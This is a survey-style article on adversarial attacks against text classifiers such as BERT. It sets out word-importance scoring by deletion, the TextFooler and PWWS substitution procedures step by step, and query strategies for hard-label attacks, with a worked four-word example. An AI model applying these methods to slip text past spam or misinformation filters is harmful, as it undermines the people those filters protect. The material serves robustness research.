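# Word-deletion and word-substitution attacks on language models, and how they differ from searches for the smallest sufficient input

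## What does it mean to attack a text model by changing its words?

A word-level attack starts from a text that a model handles correctly and changes a few of its words until the model's answer is wrong. A deletion attack removes the words, while a substitution attack replaces them, usually with near-synonyms. Minimal-input probes instead remove as many words as possible while keeping the model's answer the same, and the remaining words show how little text the model needed. Researchers have used both kinds of method mainly on text classifiers, the programs that sort e-mail into spam and not spam, or reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Both often start by measuring how far the model's confidence falls when one word is removed.

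The idea is older than the neural networks that made it famous. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to 1988 and to work in 2004 on linear spam filters, which added up separate pieces of evidence. The effect of an attack is still easiest to see in a linear model.

### From words to a label

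A classifier computes with numbers, so the first step is to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) describe three ways to do this in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The oldest counts how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text. One-hot encoding gives every word a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Neural models mostly end up using dense vectors, or embeddings, which are much shorter and are trained so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers.

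The step from numbers to a label is simplest in logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use to introduce text classification in *Speech and Language Processing*. Training on labelled examples gives each feature of the text a weight, positive if the feature is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against it. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability of "positive". The classifier answers "positive" if this probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the total exceeds 0, since σ(0) = 0.5. In the textbook's example, a short film review contains three favourable words, each with a weight of 2.5, and two unfavourable ones, each with a weight of −5. With a few minor features,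 the total is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70, so the review is classified as positive.

A smaller example is easier to take apart. Suppose the whole review is "brilliant moving funny slow". The weights are 3 for "brilliant", 2 for "moving", 2 for "funny" and −1 for "slow", and the bias is −2. The total is

3 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 4,

which is above 0, so the answer is "positive", with a probability of about 0.98. The bias matters here. An empty review would score −2 and come out as "negative", so the words have to supply more than two points between them before the answer is "positive". This four-word review will return whenever a method needs a concrete case.

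Real classifiers are less transparent. A model with more than two labels computes a score for each label, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and outputs the most probable label. Jurafsky and Martin compare the computation in a neural network to many logistic regressions stacked on top of one another. Because of this stacking, a word no longer has one fixed weight, and the effect of "slow" can depend on whether "never" comes before it.

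Many of the experiments on word-level attacks target BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018 that developers fine-tune, or train further, on labelled examples of a single task. The evidence is mixed on whether large language models have made such classifiers obsolete. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sentiment and two topic datasets. The small models matched the large ones and often beat them, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most of the prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like classifier on sentiment, but the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of the prompted models on topic and genre. Newer large models may well have changed the accuracy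 comparison since, but the difference in cost may decide the choice for someone sorting millions of messages a day.

### The tasks

Five tasks account for most of the experiments. Sentiment analysis classifies a review as positive or negative. News topic classification sorts an article into one of a few subjects; in AG News, the usual dataset, these are world, sports, business, and science and technology.

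In textual entailment, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, a premise about a man and a woman dancing in the street contradicts the hypothesis that the dancers are two men. In reading comprehension, the model receives a paragraph and a question and marks the part of the paragraph that answers the question. Visual question answering uses a picture instead of a paragraph. Given a photograph of a yellow flower and a question about its colour, the model should answer "yellow".

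The effect of changing one word depends partly on the length of the text, which varies widely between datasets. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) lists average lengths of 215 words for the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, 43 for AG News and 8 for SNLI, an entailment dataset built from image captions. A one-word change is easier to overlook in an average film review than in an average SNLI text, where it affects an eighth of the words.

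### Adversarial examples, in pictures and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, although a person would still give the right answer. The second half of the definition does a lot of work. The glossary entry in Vassilev and colleagues asks only for a modified input that makes the model misclassify or misbehave, and by that standard an attacker could rewrite a rave as a pan and claim success when the label changed. Jin and colleagues therefore write down two requirements for a valid adversarial text:

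F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε.

F is the model, X the original text and X_adv the altered one. Sim measures how similar the two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. They add that people should still assign the same label, and that the altered text should keep its meaning and read as natural language. A formula can enforce the change in the model's label exactly, but it can enforce similarity only as well as Sim measures it. Much of the later dispute about these attacks is about the quality of that measure.

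The term comes from image recognition, where the requirement is much easier to meet. A picture is a grid of continuous values, so an attacker can change the model's label by shifting every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method, which Zhang and colleagues name as the image attack most imitated in text, does this in a single step. It computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the input values increases the model's error fastest, and moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction.

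Nothing like this works directly on words, because words are discrete, and no word lies one hundredth of the way from "brilliant" to "dull". An attacker can nudge the embedding of "brilliant" by a hundredth, but the new vector generally won't match any word, so there is no text to send to the model. People also notice changes to text. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks on language models, points out that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are identical. Attackers therefore settle for a text that either looks almost the same, as with a small typo, or means the same. Word-level attacks with synonyms try to keep the meaning.

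Attacks that change words most easily go wrong by changing the meaning of the text. Zhang and colleagues observe that altering single pixels does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal, whereas deleting one negation can reverse what a sentence claims. If an attacker deletes "not" from "not worth seeing", the label should change too, so a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

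### Scoring a word by taking it away

If each change risks the meaning, an attacker wants to make few of them and to make them where they count. The standard guide is the word importance score. In the notation of Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, slightly simplified, the importance of word i is

g(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i).

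Here x is the text, y is the answer the model originally gave, and f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. A large positive score means this probability drops sharply when the word is removed. A score near zero means removing the word hardly changes the probability, even though the word may be important to a reader.

In the four-word review it is convenient to use the total in place of the probability. Removing "brilliant" lowers the total from 4 to 1, so its importance is 3. The full set looks like this:

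| Word removed | Total without it | Importance, using the total | Importance, using the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| moving | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| funny | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| slow | 5 | −1 | −0.01 |

The scores in the third column equal the weights because the model only adds. The probabilities put the words in the same order but distort the gaps between them, since the sigmoid flattens out near 1. They also depend on the other words in the text. Removing "brilliant" lowers the probability by 0.61 if "moving" is already gone, instead of 0.25, although its weight is still 3. In a neural network, even a word's underlying contribution can change when other words do, so a ranking computed once on the full text may be out of date after the first change.

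Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found many words whose removal improved the model's prediction, as with "slow". They used an early version of the measure, the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. One of the words that hurt the prediction most was "revelatory", in an unfavourable review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. The word usually signals praise, and it pulled the model towards the wrong label. Li and colleagues score the correct label, whereas Feng and colleagues score the model's own answer. These are the same for an attacker who, as is normal, skips any text that the model already gets wrong.

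Computing the scores takes one run of the model for each word left out, plus one for the full text. That is five runs for the review and over two hundred for an average IMDB review. Anyone with access to the model's internals can approximate all the scores in a single forward and backward pass by multiplying each word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. Feng and colleagues report that in their experiments this shortcut picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive method.

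### What the attacker can see

Whether an attacker can compute these scores depends on their access to the model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts text attacks into four classes by the access they require. Gradient-based attacks, also called white-box attacks, need full knowledge of the model. Score-based attacks need only its output probabilities, and decision-based attacks need only its predicted label. Blind attacks use no information from the model and rarely do well.

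Jin and colleagues remark that finding the important words is trivial with gradients. An attacker who has only confidence scores can send the text to the model repeatedly, removing a different word each time, and record the probabilities. Each such call is a query. This method fails if the model returns only the label. In the four-word review, for example, the four shortened versions have totals of 1, 2, 2 and 5. All are above 0, so the attacker gets "positive" four times and learns nothing about which word matters most.

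Researchers disagree about which of these situations is realistic. Jin and colleagues treat access to confidence scores as part of the ordinary black-box setting, in which the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) calls that assumption unrealistic and uses only the top label, an approach now known as a hard-label attack. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, agree, arguing that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores. They also stress that queries cost money and that sending hundreds of nearly identical texts in a row may give the attacker away. Their hard-label method, tested on six models from BERT to GPT-4o, makes up for the missing scores by counting how often a change at each position has already flipped the label.

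Both sides are partly right, because they assume different attackers. Valdes Gonzalez notes that a fine-tuned classifier produces a probability for every label, while large language model interfaces typically return only an answer or likelihoods that are hard to compare between providers. The owner of a classifier can therefore run a score-based attack on it at any time. A high success rate is useful to know about before release, but it is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

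### Two opposite questions

The importance scores of the four-word review can be used in two ways. An attacker starts at the top of the ranking and looks for words whose deletion changes the answer. No single deletion is enough here, so the attacker must delete at least two words. In 2016, Li and colleagues posed this problem as finding the smallest number of words whose removal changes the model's decision. They wanted to explain the decision, and they distinguished this from searching for adversarial examples, which they saw as a way to expose a model's flaws.

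The other use removes words from the bottom up to find which ones must stay for the answer to hold. Here "slow" can go at once because the total rises without it, and trimming can continue as long as the total stays above 0. Feng and colleagues made this a procedure called input reduction, which keeps removing the least important word for as long as the model gives its original answer. The trimmed text is a warning sign when a reader can no longer give any answer with confidence but the model still does. In an attack, by contrast, the result counts as a model error only if a reader of the altered text still gives the original answer.

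*PivotAttack* (2026), a hard-label attack, first searches for a set of words that is usually enough to keep the label the same when the rest of the text changes. It then replaces those words with synonyms to flip the label.

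## How do attacks find the words that matter, and what happens when they delete them?

Most word-level attacks begin by ranking the words. The simplest method leaves out each word in turn, as with the four-word review, and takes about one query per word. A common variant instead replaces each word in turn with a placeholder, usually the model's token for words outside its vocabulary. This keeps the text at its original length and takes the same number of queries.

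In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much each word mattered by replacing it with blank spaces. In their example, a classifier assigned a 70-word description of a television series to the category "film" with 95.5% confidence. They queried the classifier 70 times, blanking out a different word each time. Hiding "television" lowered the confidence by 42.2 percentage points, and hiding "British" lowered it by 26.9.

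*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) adds a rule for words whose removal changes the label by itself. Such a word's score is the probability of the old label before the removal plus the probability of the new label after it. With two labels, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so these words score at least 1 and rank ahead of all other words, which can score at most 0.5. *BufferSearch* (2023) describes how TextFooler, the substitution attack by Jin and colleagues, also treats these words as a separate case.

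### The gradient shortcut, and what the ranking is worth

An attacker with access to the model's internals can avoid these queries by using the gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) estimates the effect of every possible single-character swap in a text with one forward and one backward pass. Testing the swaps directly would take a forward pass for each.

The estimate assumes that the output's slope stays the same when a word is deleted, but in the four-word review the slope changes. At a total of 4, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.018, so the estimated importance of "brilliant" is 3 × 0.018, or roughly 0.05. Deleting the word actually lowers the probability by 0.25, because the curve steepens as the total drops. The estimate still ranks the words correctly here because it multiplies every weight by the same slope, but it may not do so for a neural network.

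In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of ranking matters to an attacker by changing only the search and holding the rest of a substitution attack fixed. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older network that processes a text word by word. The figures below are for BERT, with replacement words from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The last row is a greedy search that uses no ranking and instead retries changes at every position after each step.

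| Order of attack | Success on Yelp reviews | Queries | Success on SNLI | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By deleting each word | 91.9% | 364 | 84.8% | 47 |
| By inserting the unknown token | 92.3% | 344 | 85.1% | 47 |
| By gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 68.4% | 25 |
| Random | 72.3% | 279 | 82.6% | 30 |
| Greedy search, no ranking | 93.2% | 3,668 | 87.3% | 77 |

Deleting and masking words work almost equally well for ranking them. Using the gradient takes less computation but does worse, and on SNLI it does worse than chance. One likely reason is that Yoo and colleagues ranked words by the length of the gradient vector. A length has no sign, so a word that counts against the answer, like "slow", can rank as high as one that supports it. Feng and colleagues multiplied the embedding by the gradient, which keeps the sign.

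The benefit of ranking also depends on the replacement words. When these came from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, the attack on BERT's Yelp classifier succeeded 54.3% of the time with the deletion ranking and 53.9% with a random order. The attack may go through every word before it stops, so it can still succeed with a bad order.

Scoring one word at a time misses important words when they are redundant. For example, a classifier might answer "positive" whenever a review contains "moving" or "funny". If a review contains both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but removing both flips the answer. LIME, a general method for explaining classifiers, addresses this by hiding many random groups of words and fitting a small linear model to the results. It uses that model's weights as importance scores.

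Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, compared LIME with the usual one-word scores and preferred LIME for 3 of their 15 combinations of task and model. LIME needed many more queries, even after they cut the number of samples with hidden words from 5,000 to 500 per text.

A faster alternative is to rank the whole vocabulary once. Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, trained a small network and scored each word by how strongly it activated the network's filters. This took 164 seconds for 40,000 texts, compared with 6,323 seconds for a method that analysed every text separately. Their attack then scrambled letters inside the chosen words, which for these models amounts to replacing each word with the unknown token. The general ranking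 did slightly less damage than the separate ones on IMDB film reviews, and more on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. But a ranking learned on film reviews did less damage on Stack Overflow than choosing words at random.

### Deleting until the label flips

Once the words are ranked, the simplest deletion attack is greedy. It removes the top word, queries the model, and repeats until the label changes. In the four-word review, it first removes "brilliant", which has an importance of 3. The total falls from 4 to 1, and the label is still "positive". It then removes "moving", which lowers the total to −1 and changes the label to "negative". The attack takes five queries for the ranking and one for each deletion.

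The remaining text is "funny slow". Some readers would still call this a positive review, but many would call it mixed, and if a reader calls it negative, as the model does, the text is not an adversarial example. This difficulty is general because the words a good classifier relies on most are largely the words a reader relies on too, so an attack that deletes them deletes the evidence for the right answer.

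### The smallest set whose removal changes the answer

For someone who wants to explain a decision, as Li and colleagues did, this is no difficulty at all. They wrote their search as an optimisation problem:

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e).

Here e is the text, D is a set of its words, |D| is the number of words in D, and L gives the model's label. The solution is always a minimal deletion set, meaning that every word in it is needed to change the label. But a minimal deletion set is not always a solution, because a text can have several minimal deletion sets of different sizes.

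Solving the problem exactly means trying combinations of words, and a text of N words has 2^N of them. For a 120-word text, that is more than 10^36. Even knowing that five words were enough would leave about 190 million sets of five to try. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) could search exhaustively only on short texts, typically of ten tokens or fewer.

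Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a policy, to choose which words to delete. For each word, the policy receives the classifier's internal representation and outputs a probability of removing it. Sampling a decision for every word gives the set D of deleted words, and the classifier, which stays fixed, labels the remaining text. The reward is 1/|D| if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, so changing the label with two deletions earns 1/2, while needing ten earns only 1/10.

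They also subtract a penalty,

Ω = γ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|,

where z_t is 1 if the policy removes word t and 0 if it keeps it, and the sum runs over neighbouring words in the same sentence. Every switch between keeping and removing costs γ, so the policy does better by cutting out a whole phrase than by picking words here and there.

In the four-word review, deleting any two of the three favourable words flips the label (the totals are −1, −1 and 0, and "positive" requires more than 0), so the reward for each pair is 1/2 before the penalty. Deleting "brilliant moving" involves one switch, "moving funny" two, and "brilliant" with "funny" three. If γ is 0.1, the final rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the policy should learn to prefer deleting "brilliant moving".

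During training, the policy samples a set of deletions and receives a reward. If the reward is higher than another network predicted for that text, training makes those choices more likely. This usually leads to better sets of deletions, but it can't guarantee the smallest set.

The experiment used about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words, in which guests also scored separate aspects of their stay from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues looked at value, rooms, service and location. Guests who like one aspect of a hotel tend to like the others, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has linked the right words to the right aspect. For each aspect, the researchers therefore picked the 50,000 reviews in which its score differed most from the others.

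Li and colleagues then trained policies for two classifiers: an LSTM that runs over the text in both directions, and a memory network, which uses attention to weight individual words and sentences. The policies mostly erased opinions about the aspect being rated. The LSTM needed more deletions before its rating changed, and its policy sometimes erased passages about other aspects or about the hotel in general. They concluded that the memory network was the better model because its decisions depended on the relevant phrases.

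This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the published comparison shows only sample reviews with the erased words marked, not a count over the whole dataset. The LSTM was also a weak classifier, choosing the correct one of five scores for only 30% of reviews on rooms and 51% on location. Many of the decisions being explained were therefore wrong, so an odd set of erased words may reflect the model's poor accuracy more than a flaw in the explanation.

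Li and colleagues acknowledged that their technique was closely related to adversarial examples. Besides the difference in purpose, they noted that erasure removes whole words instead of slightly changing continuous values. Their formula also sets no condition on what a reader would answer.

Ranking words and searching over combinations of them can give quite different sets. Hase and colleagues compared the two on the related task of choosing between 5% and 50% of the words to remove so that BERT's confidence fell as far as possible. Their best search started from ten random sets, made small changes to each and kept the changes that lowered confidence further. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times. On SNLI, the search lowered confidence by 88 points and LIME's ranking lowered it by 82. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, the figures were 73 and 52. A ranking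 does nearly as well as a search on short texts, but on longer ones it can miss combinations that lower confidence much more.

### Deletion as an attack

The first attacks to use deletion combined it with other edits and limited which words could be removed, to preserve the text's meaning. Liang and colleagues inserted phrases, modified words with typos or look-alike characters, and removed only supporting words, such as inessential adjectives or adverbs. Removing "British" from the description of the television series lowered the model's confidence from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the label.

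That was typical of the 26 successful attacks they list on a classifier with 14 categories. Removal played a part in 15 of them but was enough alone in only one, while insertion alone was enough in six. When 23 students classified a mixture of original and altered texts, they were right about 94% of the time on the originals and 95% on the altered versions. The altered texts clearly kept their meaning, but people had composed them with some care, taking about 15 minutes each, and the result covers all three kinds of edit, not just removal.

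Samanta and Mehta automated the process. Their program goes down the ranking and removes a word if it is an adverb with a high score. Otherwise it tries to insert an adverb before an adjective, and if it can't, it replaces the word. Adverbs seemed safe to remove because a sentence usually stays grammatical without them. The attack cut the accuracy of a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short runs of words, from 74.5% to 32.6% on IMDB reviews and from 63.4% to 50.1% on Twitter posts, where the task was to guess the author's gender.

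These figures again combine all the edits, and most of the drop in accuracy on IMDB came from the replacement words. When the attack did not use a list of words that mean different things in different film genres, accuracy fell only to 57.3%. The attack also did not always limit itself to adverbs. In one printed example, it deleted the adjective "interesting", leaving praise for a film that "made for an 2 hours".

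*Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (Samadi and Sullivan, 2024) is the most direct test of deletion by itself. Samadi and Sullivan first deleted ten random words from each of 99,000 copies of IMDB reviews, and 12,873 of the copies (13%) fooled a CNN. Of those successful copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun and 77.5% at least one verb, which they took as a sign that the classifier was especially vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs. But nouns are so common that, if they make up one word in six, ten random deletions will include at least one about 84% of the time, whether or not nouns matter to the model.

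For the main experiment, they trained a second network to predict which deletions would fool the classifier. They made 100 copies of each of 100 reviews and removed a fixed share of words from every copy, choosing among nouns, verbs and adjectives. They then kept the 100 copies that the second network rated most likely to fool the classifier. The CNN's accuracy on those copies was as follows.

| Share of words removed | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
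|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test accuracy) | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

On Amazon and Yelp, accuracy falls steadily as more words are deleted. On IMDB, the smallest deletion lowers accuracy most, and Samadi and Sullivan infer that the choice of words matters more than their number. They give an example in which deleting a single adjective turns a negative review positive. They may be right, but the numbers are hard to interpret because each one covers only the 100 most promising copies out of 10,000. Those may include several copies of the same review, so a few vulnerable reviews could account for the dip at 1%. The table shows how much damage well-chosen deletions can do, but provides little information about the average review. No human readers checked whether a Yelp review was still recognisably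 positive or negative after losing 15% of its words, all of them nouns, verbs or adjectives.

For transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, the evidence does not separate the effects of deletion from those of substitution. Fazla and colleagues extended an attack called BeamAttack so that at each step it could replace a word, delete it or leave it alone. The attack used beam search, which kept several of the most promising partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. On five misinformation tasks, such as detecting propaganda and rumours, it succeeded on 80% to 100% of texts against BERT. Against a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that had been trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on 87% to 100%.

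Human judges rated the altered texts much less favorably, finding that 7% of a sample kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that deletion caused much of the nonsense, though they don't give a separate success rate for deletion. The sample came from one fact-checking dataset and almost entirely from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa, which required heavier editing, so the other altered texts may be better.

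Deletion also gives an attacker few options. A word can only be kept or deleted, as *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) points out, while a substitution can use any word in a dictionary. Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T possible replacements for each. For the four-word review, deletion allows 15, and substitution with ten synonyms per word allows 14,640. *SEPP* (2021), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, judges that deleting or inserting words makes a text less fluent, but replacing them does not.

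So later attacks mostly delete words to rank them, then attack by substituting words. In the four-word review, an attacker would use the deletion scores to pick out "brilliant" and then look for a word that means nearly the same but has a much lower weight. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), *TextFooler* still scores each word by removing it or replacing it with a placeholder.

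### What stands in for a missing word?

Testing a model without a word requires choosing what to do at that word's position. One can close the gap, insert a mask or unknown token, or use a neutral vector, such as all zeros or the average of all word vectors. These choices lead to different scores. Liang and colleagues report that "British" contributed 26.9 points when they blanked it out and 35.0 when they removed it from the same text.

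In the four-word review, deleting "brilliant" and closing the gap gives the word an importance of 3. If the average word in the vocabulary has a weight of 0.5, replacing "brilliant" with an average word lowers the total by only 2.5. A mask token that never occurred in training is worse, because its weight is still the random number it started with. If that number is −1.5, "brilliant" scores 4.5 and "slow" scores 0.5, as though "slow" supported the answer "positive". The ranking of the words by importance stays the same in this additive model, but it can change in a neural network.

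All these stand-ins produce texts unlike the ones the model saw in training, so its answers can depend on chance, and Hase and colleagues base their objection on this. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, and no training example taught the model how to classify it. The model's answer therefore depends on the random starting values and the training settings, and so does every importance score calculated from it. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but here it partly reflects those starting values and settings.

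To test how much the stand-in matters, they trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens under every method, so any difference in accuracy came from the stand-in. The mask token and a setting that makes the model's attention skip the missing positions did best. Closing the gap was up to 4.7 points worse for RoBERTa on SST-2, and a vector of zeros was up to 10.5 points worse for BERT.

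Their remedy is to train the model on such texts too, by adding a second copy of every example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average, improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and almost eliminated the differences between the stand-ins. But because the copies keep their original labels, the model also learns to answer confidently from as little as 5% of a text.

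After this training, removing the most important words lowered the model's confidence much less than before, with the drop shrinking by as much as 24 points on one dataset. Part of deletion's effect on an ordinary model therefore seems to come from the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of the words. The same doubt applies to Samadi and Sullivan's results, because they replaced each deleted word with a placeholder.

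Deleting a phrase from a hotel review may change the rating partly because of the gap left in the text. This problem seems minor for an attacker who only needs to rank words, since deleting and masking performed almost equally well in experiments by Yoo and colleagues. It is more serious for anyone using deletion to explain a decision, because the gap's effect can be mistaken for the phrase's importance.

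## How do substitution attacks choose their replacements?

A ranking shows an attacker where to change a text, but not which word to put there. The replacement should mean the same to a reader while giving the model less support for its answer. Such words exist because a model learns the effect of each word from its training texts, and near-synonyms can differ quite a lot in their effects.

In the four-word review, "brilliant" has a weight of 3. Suppose "splendid" has a weight of only 0.5, perhaps because few training reviews used it. Replacing "brilliant" with "splendid" lowers the total from 4 to 1.5 and the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.82, so the label stays the same. Also replacing "moving" with "touching", which has a weight of 0.5 too, lowers the total to 0. The label flips because "positive" requires a total above 0.

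The review now reads "splendid touching funny slow", which most people would still call favourable. Deleting the same two words left "funny slow", which many would call mixed. Substitution can therefore produce a real adversarial example in cases where the result of deletion is doubtful. Substitution attacks differ mainly in where they get candidate words and how they search through them.

### TextFooler, step by step

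TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, begins with the usual deletion scores, based on the probability of the original label Y. If a deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w)] + [P(Z | X without w) − P(Z | X)].

The attack then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to break the grammar. It works through the remaining words from the most important down, and does the following for each one:

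1. It collects up to 50 candidates, the words whose vectors are closest to the original word's vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each candidate into the text and compares the result with the unaltered text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. It discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
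4. It queries the model with every version that is left. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together. Jin and colleagues therefore used "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

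Suppose two candidates for replacing "brilliant" pass the checks, "splendid" and "superb", and "superb" has a weight of 2.5. "Splendid" gives a total of 1.5 and "superb" gives 3.5, so TextFooler keeps "splendid" for its lower total. The candidates for replacing "moving" are "touching" and "stirring", and "stirring" has a weight of 1. "Stirring" would leave the total at 0.5 and the label unchanged, while "touching" flips the label. The attack has used nine queries, five for the ranking and two for each replaced word.

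On real texts, the number of queries grows almost in proportion to length, at two to eight per word. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues counted 60 queries for an average SNLI text and 1,134 for an average IMDB review.

The sentence check makes the attack harder but improves the replacements. Without it, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR, a set of short film reviews, fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. In one review, the attack then replaced "place" with "mise" instead of "spot", and in another, "expressive" with "diction" instead of "affective". On SNLI, removing the check made almost no difference to the measured similarity. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in such short texts, so the check is weakest where a single word makes up most of the text.

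In the written description, the check compares each candidate text with the original, but in the printed algorithm it compares each candidate with the current, partly altered version. Under the algorithm's rule, a text could pass the check at every step and still end up far from the original.

### How much does the order matter?

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random instead of by rank, keeping the share of changed words and the rest of the attack the same. BERT's accuracy was as follows.

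| | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After the attack, with ranking | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| After the attack, with random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

The attack loses most of its effectiveness without the ranking. This seems to contradict the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, in which a random order did nearly as well as the deletion ranking on SNLI. The results probably differ because the two experiments limited different things. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of changed words at about a fifth, so a random choice used many of the changes on words that hardly mattered. In the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, the attack could continue through the whole text until it reached the words that mattered.

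Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found a result between these two. They attacked BERT on MNLI, an entailment dataset with more varied sentences than SNLI. The attack reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, to 20.2% when it used a random order, and to 27.2% even when it started with the least important words. It changed 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% of the words, respectively. A good ranking thus makes the attack more likely to succeed, but much of its value is that the attack needs fewer changes.

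Ranking by deletion also has a blind spot, because it takes no account of whether an important word has a useful synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, addressed this with an attack usually known by its initials, PWWS. For each word i, it first finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label y most:

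ΔP*_i = max over synonyms w′ of [P(y | x) − P(y | x with w′ in position i)].

It then multiplies this gain by a weight that depends on the word's saliency S_i, the fall in probability when the unknown token replaces the word:

H_i = φ(S)_i · ΔP*_i, where φ(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k).

The softmax function φ turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. PWWS sorts the words by H and makes the chosen replacements in that order until the label changes.

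Deletion gives "moving" and "funny" the same score in the four-word review, since both weigh 2. But if the only synonym for "funny" is "comical", with a weight of 1.8, replacing "funny" lowers the probability by less than 0.01, while the best replacement for "moving" lowers it by 0.06. PWWS therefore ranks "moving" well above "funny".

The saliency weights make little difference here. If the unknown token has a weight of 0, the saliency weights are 0.29 for "brilliant", 0.25 for "moving" and "funny", and 0.22 for "slow". Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so their exponentials are usually close together, and the order depends mostly on the gain from the best synonym.

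Experiments by Ren and colleagues also suggest that this gain is what matters. They used the best synonym for each word and varied the order of replacement, attacking a CNN that classified 86.6% of IMDB reviews correctly. Replacing words from left to right reduced accuracy to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Sorting by saliency alone was hardly better, at 9.6% and 14.4%. PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. But PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before making its first change, whereas TextFooler tests synonyms only for the words it reaches.

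PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and it can also replace names. It replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type, such as another place, that never occurs in training texts with the correct label. This suits an attack on a topic classifier, which may associate certain places with certain subjects. Changing the country in a news story changes the event it reports, though Ren and colleagues regard replacing names as a slight change of meaning.

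### Searching over combinations

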